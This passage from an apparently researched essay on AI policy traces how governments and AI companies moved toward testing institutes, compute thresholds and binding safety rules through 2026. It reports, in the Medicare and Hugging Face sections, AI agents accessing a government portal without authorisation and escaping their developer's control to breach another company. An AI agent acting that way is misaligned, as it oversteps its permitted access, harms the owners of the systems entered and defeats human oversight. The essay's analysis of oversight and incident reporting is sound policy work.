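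The timing strongly suggests that ChatGPT was the main reason Britain and the United States acted in 2023. ChatGPT explains less of what the EU did, because the EU had proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. European legislators were already discussing general-purpose systems in the summer of 2022, when OpenAI lobbied them. But the compute threshold entered the negotiations only in the last months of 2023.

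ChatGPT's release doesn't explain why governments chose testing institutes and compute thresholds. Officials in a hurry tend to use ideas that somebody has already worked out, and the measurement researchers had spent years working out theirs. Footnotes from the Ada Lovelace Institute are a small piece of evidence for this. They record that its researchers consulted Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after the release. ChatGPT may have prompted people to look for a plan like the one in that paper.

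People who had worked on measurement also moved into government. Matt Clifford, who had commented on a draft of the 2021 paper and interviewed its authors, helped organise Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as the prime minister's representative. Ian Hogarth, who co-wrote a yearly report on AI and an index of who owned AI chips, became chair of the British taskforce. Jade Leung went from governance work at OpenAI to being the institute's chief technology officer. In Washington, Ben Buchanan, who had praised Clark's points about measurement at the 2018 hearing, became Biden's special adviser on AI.

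These careers show that the ideas could reach government through people, but those people might have supported testing anyway. Only Leung had worked for one of the two companies, and Clifford and Hogarth were investors with their own interest in AI. Connections to a company could also be a handicap. The American centre dismissed its director, Collin Burns, in April 2026. He had worked at Anthropic, and Сизов repeats a Washington Post report that officials pushed him out for that reason.

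Events in late 2026 offer another chance to distinguish the effect of knowledge from that of alarm. On 29 November, the British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*, the institute said that companies were already using AI to help build their next models, but that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually do this alone. The next day, Burnham told MPs that attackers had probably used AI in a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

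He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions both the institute's letter and the cyberattack. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough as saying that it took both to get Burnham "truly exercised". The letter and the attack came so close together that their effects can't be separated. But the letter is the best evidence that government capacity can matter, since no British official in 2021 had a team of AI testers who could brief the prime minister from their own work.

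The institute's expertise has not yet led to a law giving it access to models. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, including no compulsory incident reporting and no legal powers to obtain models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a bill and a separate regulator that could stop dangerous training or block a release. MPs were asking for compulsory disclosure three years after the Ada Lovelace Institute raised it.

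### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows a limit of measuring AI progress. In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. According to the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said the agent had accessed information on a government website without authorisation.

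Australian officials could have detected the agent inside the portal themselves, with better security, or learned of it from OpenAI. A compute graph would not have revealed the access, and a test of products on sale would have done so only if the tester happened to reproduce what the agent did.

A reporting duty would have helped more than another measurement. The Ada Lovelace Institute had pointed to European data protection law, which requires companies to report data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. If OpenAI had complied, a 72-hour limit would have saved at least a week.

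Whittlestone and Clark had wanted governments to track harm from AI. A record of incidents could reveal patterns across them, but governments can count only the incidents that someone reports.

### Scoring the three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark predicted what would happen if governments did nothing. Some governments acted after 2023, so the predictions were not fairly tested, but they can still be compared with events, especially in countries where government monitoring remained weak.

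The first prediction, of harmful releases that governments could not deal with, was half right. Several governments lacked the tools to respond, and British ministers still have no general power to stop a release. But the best-known incidents of 2026 do not fit the part about releases well. In the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the problem was that OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing, not that a lack of oversight had let it sell a harmful product.

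The second prediction was that the information gap would widen, and that surprise releases and hurried laws would follow. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 and Anthropic's statement that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model both support the prediction about the gap. But the British institute now knows far more about some unreleased models than any government did in 2021, so the gap has not widened everywhere. The Medicare case shows that companies' systems could still surprise governments, although again this was not a harmful release.

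There is less evidence of hurried laws. Congress has still passed no broad AI law, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). British critics mostly complain that their government is too slow. The best example of a hurried law is a clause on AI incidents that the British government added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It tabled the amendment on 19 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, three months after the Hugging Face breach.

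In *Cyber security*, Miller says the clause lets the government collect information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Miller, whose company sells security for AI agents, wants the law to go further. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thinks the clause would give the government very broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The clause's drafters probably needed more time, since commentators disagree about whether it does too little or too much, but one unclear clause is weak support for the prediction.

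The third prediction was that companies would probably fill the gap with measurements that suited themselves. They did fill much of it, but nobody has shown that their measurements mainly served commercial ends. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers told the British committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. The British government, universities and non-profits such as Epoch AI filled other parts of the gap.

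Whittlestone and Clark were better at predicting that governments would remain dependent on companies than at predicting how this would cause trouble. They worried about bad products on sale and rushed laws. But the worst surprises came from systems still under development, which they would have missed by looking at AI as a customer does, and legislators were mostly slow to act.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

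Anthropic's public position changed in June 2026. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the company had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on jobs. He said these measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". He thought the dangers were now clear and wanted binding rules like those for aircraft.

Anthropic published a proposal for a law on frontier model testing alongside the essay. Its main elements were:

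- Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block or reverse a release if those tests found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious safety incidents promptly.

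The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Amodei called the second option a "regulatory markets" approach, the name Hadfield and Clark had given their similar model in 2019. The version Clark's company now proposed would apply to its own products.

Amodei argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how AI's risks would appear or how to test for them, so early laws might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. In his essay, transparency was a first step that would supply the evidence for better laws later. He cited Collingridge's dilemma mainly to explain why regulating early is difficult.

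Events did not follow that plan very closely. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. But when Amodei called for binding rules, California's law had been in force for only five months and New York's was not due to take effect until January 2027, so the reports those laws require can hardly have supplied much of the evidence that changed his mind. His main example was Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that AI posed serious risks to cybersecurity. The model's measured ability did matter, but Anthropic could measure it without help from government.

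Anthropic may also have had practical reasons to want a law. In the same month, the Commerce Department's directive forced it to withdraw two models at short notice. A law that defined the risks it covered and guarded against arbitrary decisions would be more predictable than such a directive, and would apply to Anthropic's competitors too. The proposal may still be sincere, since a power to block releases could do the company serious harm.

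OpenAI changed its position later and gave less detail. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Its chief executive had asked senators for a hands-off approach the year before. OpenAI made the call eight weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face and one day before it told Australia about the Medicare portal. It had also asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, so it was still asking for measurement.

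On 29 September several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal and external reviews of their work. The accord is voluntary, so it falls well short of what OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for. But Trump opposed stronger limits on AI, and the companies could not pass a law themselves. Signing the accord doesn't prove that the two companies had given up on binding rules, or that their earlier calls for them were sincere.

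New circumstances explain the companies' change better than the view that measurement was a first step. Their models had become more dangerous and their agents had broken into other people's systems, which would have put pressure on the companies even if nobody had graphed compute in 2018. Earlier measurement work did affect their proposals, since the law Anthropic proposed would need a compute threshold and reliable tests.

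A better test of their position is whether they support a specific bill. On 10 November 2026, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced one that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk, the agency would normally have 30 days to examine a model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.
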